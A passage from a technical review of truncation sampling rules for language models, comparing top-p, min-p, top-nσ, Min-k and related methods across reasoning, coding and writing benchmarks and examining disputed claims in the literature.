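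Halder and Dabre make the looseness argument to support their rule, Top-b, which keeps tokens whose probability is close to the top token's and allows a wider margin as entropy rises. They tested it with Gemma 3 4B on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and on GSM8K, which has school-level word problems with numerical answers.

| Rule | GPQA accuracy | Average entropy on GPQA | GSM8K accuracy |
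|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 23.9% | 0.171 | – |
| Top-k 40 | 23.3% | 0.182 | 20.9% |
| Top-b | 22.9% | 0.158 | 26.8% |
| Min-p 0.05 | 22.0% | 0.171 | 24.3% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 21.3% | 0.176 | 26.1% |
| Temperature only | 21.2% | 0.177 | – |
| Eta | 21.0% | 0.159 | – |

Every rule scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA, so these scores can't show which rule is better for reasoning. Top-b also scored lower than top-k, one of the static rules that are too loose according to the argument.

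Halder and Dabre put more weight on Top-b having the lowest entropy, which they read as a sign of decisiveness. But eta sampling had nearly the same entropy and the lowest accuracy, while top-k had the highest entropy and the second-highest accuracy. They also report that Top-b's GPQA scores varied least between random seeds, and that its entropy fell towards zero late in a response while top-p's stayed higher. We would expect any stricter rule to have both effects, whether or not its answers were right.

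On GSM8K, Top-b beat top-p by 0.7 percentage points. A score of 26% on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Top-k's deficit of about six points is less likely to be chance, and it fits the calculation for PEAKED, where a fixed *k* allows tokens ranked below the top one to be sampled.

The paper also reports that top-p's GSM8K scores had about ten times the variance of Top-b's. If runs on the same 1,000 problems differed only in their random draws, the expected variance would be at most 0.26 × 0.74 / 1,000, or about 0.00019. Top-p's reported variance of 0.00112 is nearly six times that. Either there were too few runs to estimate the variance well, or the runs differed in something besides the random draws.

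All of the GSM8K scores are surprisingly low. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports 74% for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and 96% for Qwen3-4B on 50 problems of the same kind at temperature 0.7. A score near 26% suggests a problem with the prompt, the length limit or how the researchers extracted answers. A high temperature could also explain it, but Halder and Dabre don't state the temperature of their main runs.

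The worked examples also raise doubts about the baselines. The table lists five tokens for top-k sampling, although *k* is set to 40. In another example, the three leading words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.22 and 0.13. The first two total 0.82, so a nucleus at 0.9 must include the third, but the table includes only two tokens. These results are too weak to support the argument that the baselines cut too little, which needs better tests.

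### Changing the cutoff and nothing else

La Rosa ran such a test on ten open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, holding the prompts, length limits and grading constant. Each model answered 50 GSM8K problems and 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options. The table gives MMLU-Pro accuracy for two of the models.

| Model | Temperature | No cutoff | Top-p 0.95 | Top-k 40 |
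|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7 | 61.9% | 62.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0 | 62.5% | 61.3% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.3 | 61.2% | 62.8% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 47.8% | 51.3% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 39.7% | 46.0% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 | 7.0% | 16.0% | 26.8% |

Six of the ten models, including Qwen3-4B, kept most of their accuracy as the temperature rose. For these models, cutting the tail made no clear difference at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, and the largest of 96 measured gains was 3.3 points. If distracting tokens regularly spoiled answers at these temperatures, removing them should have helped more. However, the test had too few questions to rule out a gain of up to 9 points.

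The other four models lost a lot of accuracy at 1.3, and every cutoff recovered some of it. Most of the loss came from responses that ran to the length limit or never gave an answer, while the share of wrong answers didn't rise. One response from Llama-3.1-8B began a sensible accounting calculation and ended in a string of unrelated words. The tail lowered accuracy here mainly by making the text incoherent rather than by introducing plausible wrong digits.

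La Rosa switched off the models' thinking mode, so the results may not extend to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine such models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems. They kept the temperature at 0.8 and varied *p* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

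Accuracy generally rose with *p*, contrary to the argument that looser cutoffs lower it. The choice of *p* changed some scores by up to 8 points, but such differences are uncertain on small tests. The 2024 set of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, had 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on that set to reduce the noise.

*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* adds stricter rules and higher temperatures. Six reasoning models made two attempts each at 123 problems from AIME and HMMT, a similar contest.

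| Rule | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 | 42.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 41.7% | 41.8% | 36.0% |
| P-less | 31.2% | 33.1% | 37.5% |

Nucleus sampling did best at temperature 0.6 and worst at 1.3, while the near-greedy P-less did the reverse. So whether *p* = 0.95 is too loose for mathematics depends heavily on the temperature. At 0.6 there is no sign that it is too loose, and a much stricter pool lowered the score by 11 points. At 1, min-p succeeded on 137 attempts where top-p failed, and top-p succeeded on 74 where min-p failed, which suggests that top-p was somewhat too loose. A second test, which shared three of its four models and some of its problems with the first, showed no such gap at temperature 1 but a similarly large drop for top-p at 1.3.

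Developers of reasoning models often recommend settings near the left of this table. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) lists a temperature of 0.6 with *k* = 20 and *p* = 0.95 for Qwen3's thinking mode.

The results for code are similar. Qwen3.8-27B attempted 175 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, twice each. With top-p at 0.95, it solved 62% at temperature 0.6, 61% at 1 and 51% at 1.3. With min-p, it solved about 63% at each temperature.

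Papers that propose new rules often report much larger failures, mostly at temperatures well above the usual defaults. La Rosa puts those defaults at 0.6 to 1.0. *Top-H Decoding* reports that top-p's accuracy on reasoning tests fell by up to 74% at temperature 2. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports that top-k, top-p and min-p scored close to zero on four mathematics tests at temperature 10.

*Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that GSM8K scores collapse faster than GPQA scores, and concludes that multi-step arithmetic is more sensitive to sampling noise. That may be right, but GPQA questions have four options, so guessing also keeps GPQA scores from falling as far. The paper's top-p figures come from *Top-H Decoding*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

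### Long output that has to be exact

The case for a loose cutoff is stronger when the output is both long and exact. LongProc is a set of tasks, such as turning a web page into a table, with outputs of up to 8,000 tokens. The results are scored by fixed rules rather than a language model. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* gives these averages for six models.

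| Temperature | No cutoff | Top-k 50 | Top-p 0.9 | P-less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 28.6% | 28.7% | 31.1% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 22.7% | 24.3% | 29.1% | 31.2% |
| 1.5 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 13.4% | 30.8% |

Top-k with 50 tokens did little better than no cutoff at temperature 0.7 or 1. We would expect this if most wrong draws came from a few runners-up, since a pool of 50 keeps them. Nucleus sampling removed most of the problem at 0.7 but scored about two points below P-less at 1. That gap is small but unlikely to be chance, because P-less scored higher on 274 items and lower on 193.

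High temperature lowers scores mainly by changing which tokens enter the pool. Choosing the nucleus at temperature 1 before raising the temperature to 1.5 increased the score for top-p 0.95 from 1% to 25% on five of the tasks with two Qwen3.5 models.

This problem is even worse for coding agents because they act by writing commands, and a stray character or broken quotation mark can make a command unreadable. In a test where agents based on Qwen3.5-9B had to fix 100 real software bugs, the sampling rules performed similarly at temperature 1 but very differently at 1.5.

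| Rule | Bugs fixed, temperature 1 | Bugs fixed, temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 34% | 0% |
| Top-k 50 | 37% | 3% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 36% | 1% |
| P-less | 33% | 49% |

At temperature 1.5, agents using top-k averaged 15 malformed commands per attempt across three sizes of Qwen3.5, and agents using top-p averaged 6.6. The researchers also modified a very strict rule to keep at least two tokens at every step. This raised malformed commands per attempt from 0.04 to 1.4 at temperature 1.5, and from 0.06 to 9.6 at temperature 2. The result is good direct evidence for premise 4, since a single extra candidate was enough to break commands. However, that candidate became likely only at a raised temperature. At temperature 1, even agents with no cutoff fixed about as many bugs as the rest.

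Gemma-4-31B was an exception, as its agents fixed about half of the bugs under every rule at temperature 1.5. When it wrote fiction at that temperature, the nucleus still held a median of one token, compared with tens of thousands for some other models. When a model keeps most of its probability on one token, nucleus sampling behaves much like greedy decoding and the choice of rule has little effect.

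### Which tokens decide the answer

Some tokens matter far more than others, although in this argument every token counts as a chance to fail. La Rosa cites Troshin and colleagues (2025), who attribute the accuracy lost on mathematics at high temperature to wrong tokens at a few critical positions. The cliff tokens that Ko and colleagues identified are consistent with this. Most of them in Qwen3-8B were the model's most probable token, so a tighter cutoff would not have removed them.

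Training experiments suggest that changing a few positions can be enough to improve accuracy. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, which raised its accuracy under greedy decoding from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 steps. A version trained on only about 40 "forking tokens" per step, the points where a response can branch, reached 63.6%.

Many of those tokens had little to do with arithmetic. Of the answers that this version corrected, 38% changed within the first tenth of the response, mostly because new opening tokens stopped the model from repeating the problem. The model is small and started from a very low score, so other models may depend on different tokens.

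Removing words that a model uses to start checking its work can also reduce accuracy. Luo and Chen tested a method that bans 17 words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" while Qwen3-32B reasons. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 72% to 58%, although the average loss over seven tests was 2.7 points. A strict cutoff could have a similar effect wherever it excludes such a word as too unlikely, but this experiment banned the words everywhere and doesn't measure how often a cutoff would exclude them.

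### Why greedy decoding isn't always best

Greedy decoding never draws a wrong alternative, so it should give the best results if such alternatives were the main danger. For ordinary instruction-tuned models, it often does slightly better than sampling.

*Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) compared greedy decoding with the average of six sampling runs across 12 combinations of model and test, each with 1,000 problems. Greedy decoding roughly matched the average or beat it by up to 2.8 points. In *Entropy Regularization* (2026), greedy decoding beat sampling at temperature 0.8 on mathematics and short Python programs. The results are very different for models that produce long chains of thought.

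| Model | Test | Greedy | Sampling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 84.7% | 83.7% | *Hard or Just Unreached?* |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 48.9% | 46.1% | *Hard or Just Unreached?* |
| Hermes-3-8B | GSM8K | 82.0% | 71.3% | La Rosa |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 94.5% | 95.0% | La Rosa |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | 61.7% | 73.3% | *Beyond Sharpening* |
| Six reasoning models | AIME and HMMT | 30.6% | 42.4% | *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* |

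In the table, the Hermes-3-8B result best supports the argument that the cutoffs are too loose. Sampling at temperature 0.7 lowered this model's score by about 11 points, and top-k and top-p recovered only about 3 of them. But the result comes from 50 problems, and most models in the same study showed much smaller gaps.

For reasoning models, sampling scores higher than greedy decoding, which tends to get stuck repeating itself. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found a gap of 12 to 18 points for a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, whose greedy responses often repeated themselves without ending. For Qwen2.5-Math, the two scores were within 1.7 points of each other. *Beyond Sharpening*, however, reports that greedy decoding scored less than half as well as sampling for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The results probably differ because the first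 paper scored its models after reinforcement learning, which can stop a model from repeating the problem.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured looping on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

| Model | Greedy responses that loop |
|---|---|
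| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models learned from QwQ-32B's output, so if they had learned it perfectly, they would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B does. Pipis and colleagues therefore trace much of the looping to errors in what the models learned, which they say can make the top token a bad choice.

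Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training text continues with the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four similar ones, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each a probability of 14%. Restating the fact is then the most probable option at 30%, so greedy decoding will choose it, and may choose it again whenever the same decision comes up. Sampling at least has a 14% chance of taking the correct step.

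This is the reverse of premise 2, since the most probable token makes no progress and a strict cutoff would remove any token that does. As expected, looping was more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. A higher temperature largely stopped the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

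### Voting over many answers

Sampling also helps when there is time for several attempts. Self-consistency samples many solutions to a problem and returns the most common final answer. Greedy decoding gains nothing from such a vote because it produces the same solution every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the classic result, in which voting over 40 samples raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

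To see why voting works, suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of attempts and divides the rest evenly among six wrong ones. A single attempt is more likely to be wrong than right, but over many attempts the right answer gets about four times as many votes as any other. A sampling error in one solution is then unlikely to change the final answer, which weakens premise 4. But if a single wrong answer came up in 45% of attempts, adding votes would make that answer more likely to win.

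*Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) reports that 64.9% of outputs were correct with voting at temperature 0.8 and *p* = 0.9, compared with 56.2% under greedy decoding. As in the other voting studies here, the comparison shows that varied solutions help, but it doesn't isolate the cutoff's effect or show how large the pool of candidate tokens should be.

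On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each of 198 GPQA questions from two small models. Choosing the most common answer raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively. The averages rose because of large gains on a minority of questions.

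Language models seem to repeat their mistakes more consistently when they reason before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers to the same problem from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 51% of the time with thinking on and 38% with it off. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were 49% and 30%.

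In a wider comparison on the same problems, voting over eight samples added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for other models. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, and most of the difference arose because the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with.

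## Rules that hold a different quantity fixed

Objections to top-k and nucleus sampling have led to about a dozen other truncation rules, many of them described as adaptive. Nearly all still have a parameter that stays the same at every step, but the quantity this parameter fixes differs from rule to rule.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, put 13 rules, including sampling with no cutoff, into a common form. Eleven of the 13 keep every token above some point in the probability ranking and drop the rest, so they can differ only in where they cut.

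### Five fixed quantities

| Rule | Keeps token *v* if | What the user fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | its rank is at most *k* | a number of tokens |
| Nucleus (top-p) | the tokens ranked above it total less than *p* | a share of the probability |
| Epsilon | $p(v) > \varepsilon$ | an absolute probability |
| Min-p | $p(v) \ge r\,p_{\max}$ | a ratio to the top token |
| Top-nσ | $z_v \ge z_{\max} - n\sigma$ | a distance in logits, in standard deviations |

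In these formulas, $p_{\max}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the top token's probability and logit, and σ is the standard deviation of the logits across the whole vocabulary.

Hewitt and colleagues proposed epsilon sampling to keep any token too probable to be a product of smoothing. With the probability threshold ε set to 0.0003, it keeps the alternatives to "is" after "My name" that a nucleus at 0.95 removes. It does badly when every token is improbable. After the single word "The", a nucleus from GPT-2 contains more than 10,000 tokens, and ε would have to be impractically small to keep as many.

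Min-p sets its probability threshold at a fixed ratio *r* of the top token's probability. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend an *r* of 0.05 to 0.1. Baker had the idea and shared it with hobbyists, who were using it before the paper appeared.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) based the rule in *Top-nσ* on the bell-shaped noise in the logits, described earlier. The top logit usually lies more than ten standard deviations above the mean. Their rule keeps tokens whose logits are within *n* standard deviations of the top logit, and they suggest *n* = 1.

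Min-p and top-nσ are closely related, because the softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. A min-p rule that keeps tokens at least 5% as probable as the top one also keeps logits within ln 20, or 3.0, of the top. Top-nσ is equivalent to min-p with a ratio of $e^{-n\sigma}$, which is 0.15 for *n* = 1 and σ = 1.9, the value Tang and colleagues treat as typical. This ratio changes with σ at each step, whereas min-p's ratio is fixed. Tang and colleagues therefore call min-p a static cut in logit space, despite its reputation for adapting.

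### Thresholds that move with entropy

Eta sampling, also from Hewitt and colleagues, lowers the epsilon threshold when the distribution is flat:

$$p(v) > \min\left(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-H}\right)$$

At the suggested ε of about 0.0009, eta sampling's entropy-dependent term sets the threshold only when the effective number of options, $e^H$ with entropy $H$ in nats, exceeds $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or about 33. When the distribution is more peaked than that, eta and epsilon sampling apply the same threshold. When it is flatter, eta's threshold is 3% of the probability each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy.

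Typical sampling, which Meister and colleagues proposed, orders the tokens differently. It sorts them by how close their surprisal is to the entropy,

$$\left|\ln\frac{1}{p(v)} - H\right|$$

and takes tokens from the top of that list until they hold a chosen share of the probability. This can exclude the most probable token. Suppose one token has probability 0.40 and 60 others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 3.13, which is closer to the surprisal of the improbable tokens (4.61) than to that of the top one (0.92). With a share of 0.5, the decoder keeps 50 of the improbable tokens and drops the token at 40%. Khanbayov and Kurban found that typical sampling with a share of 0.2 left out the top token at 8.8% of the steps they logged.

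Top-b, the rule of Halder and Dabre, is min-p with a ratio that falls as entropy rises:

$$p(v) \ge p_{\max}\left[1 - b\left(1 + \frac{H}{H_{\max}}\right)\right]$$

$H_{\max}$ is the entropy of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and the user sets *b*. With *b* = 0.3, the ratio falls from 0.7 at zero entropy to 0.4 at the maximum, so even the loosest cutoff is far stricter than min-p at 0.05. If *b* is above 0.5, the bracket can fall below zero, which removes the cutoff. At *b* = 0.9, Top-b would keep all 50,000 tokens of MIDDLING, although the top token there has a probability of 80%.

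P-less sampling is the main exception among these rules because it holds no quantity fixed. Its threshold is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution would give the same token, $\sum_u p(u)^2$, so the user has no parameter to set. *p-less Sampling* (2025) presents this as an advantage over min-p, whose results depend on the choice of ratio.

### Cutting where the scores drop

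Other rules cut the sorted list at a natural break. *Tail Free Sampling*, a 2019 blog post, measures how sharply the curve of sorted probabilities bends at each rank. It keeps tokens from the top of the list until they account for most of the total bending, such as 95%.

The post compared this rule at 13,800 positions in human-written stories with a nucleus at *p* = 0.69, which keeps about the same probability on average. The two cut at the same place in only 15% of cases. In one extreme case, the new rule kept 16 tokens with 21% of the probability, while the nucleus kept 637. About 70% of draws from that nucleus would have come from the extra 621 tokens. The comparison does not show whether those tokens were bad continuations, and the post admits that attempts to show better text had stalled.

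Min-k, from April 2026, applies a similar idea to the logits. With the logits sorted from the top, it finds the rank *i* at which

$$w_i = \frac{z_{(i)} - z_{(i+1)}}{i\,R}$$

is largest, where $R$ is the range from the highest logit to the lowest, and it cuts there. Dividing by *i* favours drops near the top. For very flat distributions, a fallback keeps at least τ/*R* tokens, rounded down, with τ set to 3.

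Under this formula, Min-k keeps two tokens only if the drop after the second is more than twice the drop after the first, and ten tokens only if the drop after the tenth is more than ten times the drop after the first. On a smooth power-law curve like the one Hu and Tang found in Llama 3.1, no later drop is large enough to meet this condition, so the pool is always a single token.

*Min-k Sampling* also reports that accuracy barely changes as τ goes from 1 to 10, and presents this as evidence of robustness. A simpler explanation is that τ seldom has any effect. Even at τ = 10, the fallback keeps a second token only if the logits of the whole vocabulary span a range of 5 or less, but the top logit is usually well over 10 above the average.

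### The same three distributions

The next table applies the rules to PEAKED, MIDDLING and FLAT at temperature 1. These examples had 4, 5 and 1,000 acceptable tokens, respectively, in the earlier scoring.

| Rule and setting | PEAKED | MIDDLING | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 1 | about 29,170 | 970 |
| Typical 0.95 | 1 | about 29,170 | 970 |
| Epsilon 0.0009 | 4 | 5 | 1,000 |
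| Eta 0.0009 | 4 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Min-p 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Top-nσ, *n* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Top-b, *b* = 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| P-less | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Min-k | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Every rule from epsilon down avoids the two worst failures, the 29,170 tokens in MIDDLING and the loss of 960 good tokens in FLAT. Epsilon and eta get all three pools exactly right, but largely because of their settings. Min-p at 0.01 would also get them right, while epsilon at 0.001 would reject every token in FLAT and fall back on the top one.

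The five rules at the bottom are stricter and keep only the top token in MIDDLING. That is exactly right if no other token is acceptable, but it removes 9% of the true probability if the four runners-up are acceptable too.

Min-k's result for FLAT depends on the 1,000 leading tokens being exactly equal. If one of them were 1% more probable than the rest, the drop after it would be 0.01, exceeding the weighted drop of 0.0078 after the thousandth, and the pool would shrink from 1,000 tokens to one. *Min-k Sampling* points out a weakness in top-nσ, which is that σ mostly reflects the spread of the background tokens. In MIDDLING, whose invented tail is perfectly flat, σ is only 0.10, so top-nσ would reject a runner-up 90% as probable as the top token.

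### Why temperature moves some cutoffs

Raising the temperature *T* shrinks the gaps between the logits, which are divided by *T*. A probability threshold stays fixed, so it admits more tokens as *T* rises. For min-p, a ratio of *r* after temperature scaling corresponds to $r^T$ in the original distribution. With *r* = 0.1, a token needs 10% of the top token's original probability at temperature 1, but only 1% at temperature 2.

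In an example from *Turning Up the Heat*, the prompt is a sentence about rainbows that breaks off at "dispersion of". At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, so min-p at 0.1 keeps only "light". At temperature 3, the probabilities are 34.4% and 8.1%, so min-p also keeps "sunlight", and the decoder picks it about one time in five.

Top-nσ selects the same tokens at any temperature. Its condition is $z_v \ge z_{\max} - n\sigma$, where σ is the standard deviation of the logits, and temperature divides both σ and the gap to the top logit by the same number. The position of Min-k's largest drop also doesn't change, because temperature scales every drop by the same factor. Min-k's fallback would change, but the algorithm computes it before applying temperature.

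Making a probability threshold depend on entropy can make it less stable. If temperature 2 is applied first, eta at 0.0009 keeps all 50,000 tokens in each of the three examples, because the higher entropy lowers its threshold below the tail probabilities. In FLAT, no token meets epsilon's threshold, because even the leading tokens fall to 0.0005. The flat tails exaggerate how many tokens eta keeps, but measurements on real models show similar growth in the pool of kept tokens for some rules. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* logged this pool at each step while ten models wrote fiction and non-fiction.

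| Rule | Median pool, temperature 1 | Median pool, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 |
| Top-H 0.4 | 1 | 54 |
| P-less | 1 | 21 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 14 |
| Top-nσ, *n* = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Top-H limits the entropy of the pool to a share of the full distribution's entropy. In these measurements, the tokens that p-less keeps change with temperature, contrary to La Rosa's description. The formula also implies this, because raising the temperature changes the probability that two draws match.

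If the decoder truncates before applying the temperature, the temperature no longer affects which tokens any of these rules keeps. In the same experiments, Top-H, min-p and p-less stopped collapsing at high temperature with this order. Nucleus sampling improved less, because the nucleus sometimes includes a long tail even at temperature 1, and raising the temperature afterwards increases the tail's share of the probability. In MIDDLING, sampling at temperature 2 from a nucleus chosen at temperature 1 would draw from the tail 97% of the time.

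### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their main results, with Mistral 7B, were these.

| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% | 24.8% | 28.1% |
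| 2.0 | 0% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 24.6% |

Min-p clearly degrades more slowly than top-p as temperature rises. But both rules did best on GSM8K at a temperature of 0.7, where top-p was slightly ahead. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so min-p's lead at temperature 3 shows that the model still produced readable answers but isn't evidence that it reasoned well.

In the human evaluation, 54 people rated sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10. The original paper compared min-p only with top-p, and reported that min-p "consistently scored higher". Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found in the published data that the participants had also rated stories from plain sampling with no cutoff. The original paper had left out those ratings, a third of the total, without explanation. The revised version includes them. These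 are its average quality scores at the looser of two settings.

| Temperature | No cutoff | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
| 2 | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 |
| 3 | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 |

Standard errors are 0.15 to 0.29, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues tested min-p against both alternatives at all three temperatures, for quality and for diversity. Min-p was significantly better at the usual 5% level in five of the 12 comparisons, and in only one after correction for multiple tests. The original analysis had pooled everything into a single test, including a stricter setting with top-p at 0.1. That setting is close to greedy decoding and scored badly, partly because its three stories were so alike.

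Readers also gave 6.83 out of 10 to text sampled at temperature 3 with no cutoff, which is odd because such text is normally gibberish. The software may have been applying some other cutoff as well, in which case the study didn't compare the intended rules.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that:

- more participants said they preferred plain sampling than min-p;
- in a test with a language model as judge, min-p had about twice as many settings tried as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling;
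- from two available scores for each rule in that test, the paper gave the higher one for min-p (52.0% over 50.1%) and the lower one for top-p (50.1% over 50.4%);
- a claim that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p came from a text search with many false matches.

Nguyen and colleagues replied mainly by revising the paper. They withdrew the repository count, reported top-p's higher score, and ran a second human study with full-length stories, a new rubric and top-p at 0.9 and 0.95. They say the study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, because min-p led only under conditions where it scored lower than at gentler settings.

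The revised paper also defends comparing rules at fixed temperatures, on the grounds that users choose a temperature and keep it. That is fair for someone who needs a high temperature for some other reason, but for someone free to choose, it is better to compare the rules at their best settings, and the case for min-p is weak in that comparison. Higher temperatures also didn't add much diversity in the human ratings. Min-p's diversity score rose from 7.74 at temperature 1 to 7.96 at 2, then fell to 7.66 at 3.

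### What the Min-k paper tested

*Min-k Sampling* compared its rule with the others on four sets of reasoning problems and on creative writing, at temperatures from 1 to 10. Each baseline used a single setting from earlier work. The GSM8K results for two of the models are representative.

| Rule | Llama 3 8B, *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 3 | Qwen3-4B, *T* = 1 | *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 20 | 75.4% | 54.1% | 9.9% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
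| Top-p 0.9 | 76.3% | 46.6% | 2.5% | 92.8% | 91.7% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 75.4% | 62.7% | 28.8% | 93.2% | 91.7% |
| Top-nσ 1 | 75.4% | 73.7% | 72.6% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| Min-k | 77.4% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 93.6% | 92.7% |

At temperature 1, Min-k leads top-p by about one point on each model. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because with 1,319 problems, the standard error of a single score near 76% is 1.2 points. On a harder mathematics test, Min-k scored lowest of the five rules for Qwen3-4B at temperature 1, again by about a point. Llama 3 8B's score does collapse at higher temperatures, but Qwen3-4B lost only about a point with top-p even at temperature 3.

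Min-k's strongest result at an ordinary temperature is in creative writing. With Llama 3 8B, a language model acting as judge preferred Min-k's stories to those from greedy decoding 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.6% for top-p's stories. With Qwen3-4B, the figures were 56.0% and 54.6%. In a separate test, four people compared 200 pairs of texts from Min-k and top-nσ. They preferred Min-k in 75 pairs, top-nσ in 67 and neither in 58. The difference between the two methods was not significant.

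### When every rule gets the same tuning

Researchers who introduce a rule usually test the older rules at only one or two standard settings, so the new rule may look better only because of the settings chosen. Schaeffer and colleagues ran the largest test that corrects for this. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models with six values each of *k*, *p* and the min-p ratio, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, using three random seeds for each combination. The test used about 6,000 GPU-hours.

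They then drew equal numbers of settings for each rule and compared the rules' best GSM8K scores. Min-p matched the other rules or did slightly worse. After the min-p authors objected to the prompt format, a second run with the standard format gave nearly the same result, with min-p ahead for two of 12 models. Because this method picks each rule's best score from the whole range of temperatures, it gives little evidence about which rule performs best at high temperatures.

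*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* tested 22 sampling settings on eight models at seven temperatures from 0.7 to 3. Each model had to write 8,000 tokens, and a language model scored the text out of 10. Tuning a rule's parameter mostly changed the temperature at which the text collapsed. Min-p at 0.02 failed above 1.3 and min-p at 0.1 above 1.6, while min-p at 0.3 still scored over 4 at 2.5. Every nucleus sampling setting scored below 1.5 by temperature 1.6. Only top-nσ with *n* of 1 or less scored steadily at all temperatures, between 4.2 and 4.7.

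Across 133 combinations of setting and temperature, the average pool size predicted the score well regardless of the rule (rank correlation −0.77). This suggests that the number of tokens a rule lets in matters more than its formula. Three of the paper's five authors also wrote the min-p paper, so the test isn't independent, but the rule that performed best wasn't theirs.

### Why small differences are hard to find

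Khanbayov and Kurban worked out how often two rules actually lead to different text. Since the pool of one rule contains the pool of the other at each step, the decoder can run both together:

1. Draw a token from the larger pool.
2. If the token is also in the smaller pool, both texts receive it.
3. If it isn't, the rule with the smaller pool draws again, and the two texts go their separate ways.

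If the smaller pool holds probability $m_A$ and the larger $m_B$, the texts diverge at that step with probability $1 - m_A/m_B$. In MIDDLING, min-p at 0.05 keeps 0.80 of the probability and the nucleus at 0.95 keeps 0.95, so the texts diverge 16% of the time. In real decoding, the two pools' probabilities are usually much closer. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the texts from the same two settings had diverged in 73% of cases after 256 tokens, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 200 at each step.

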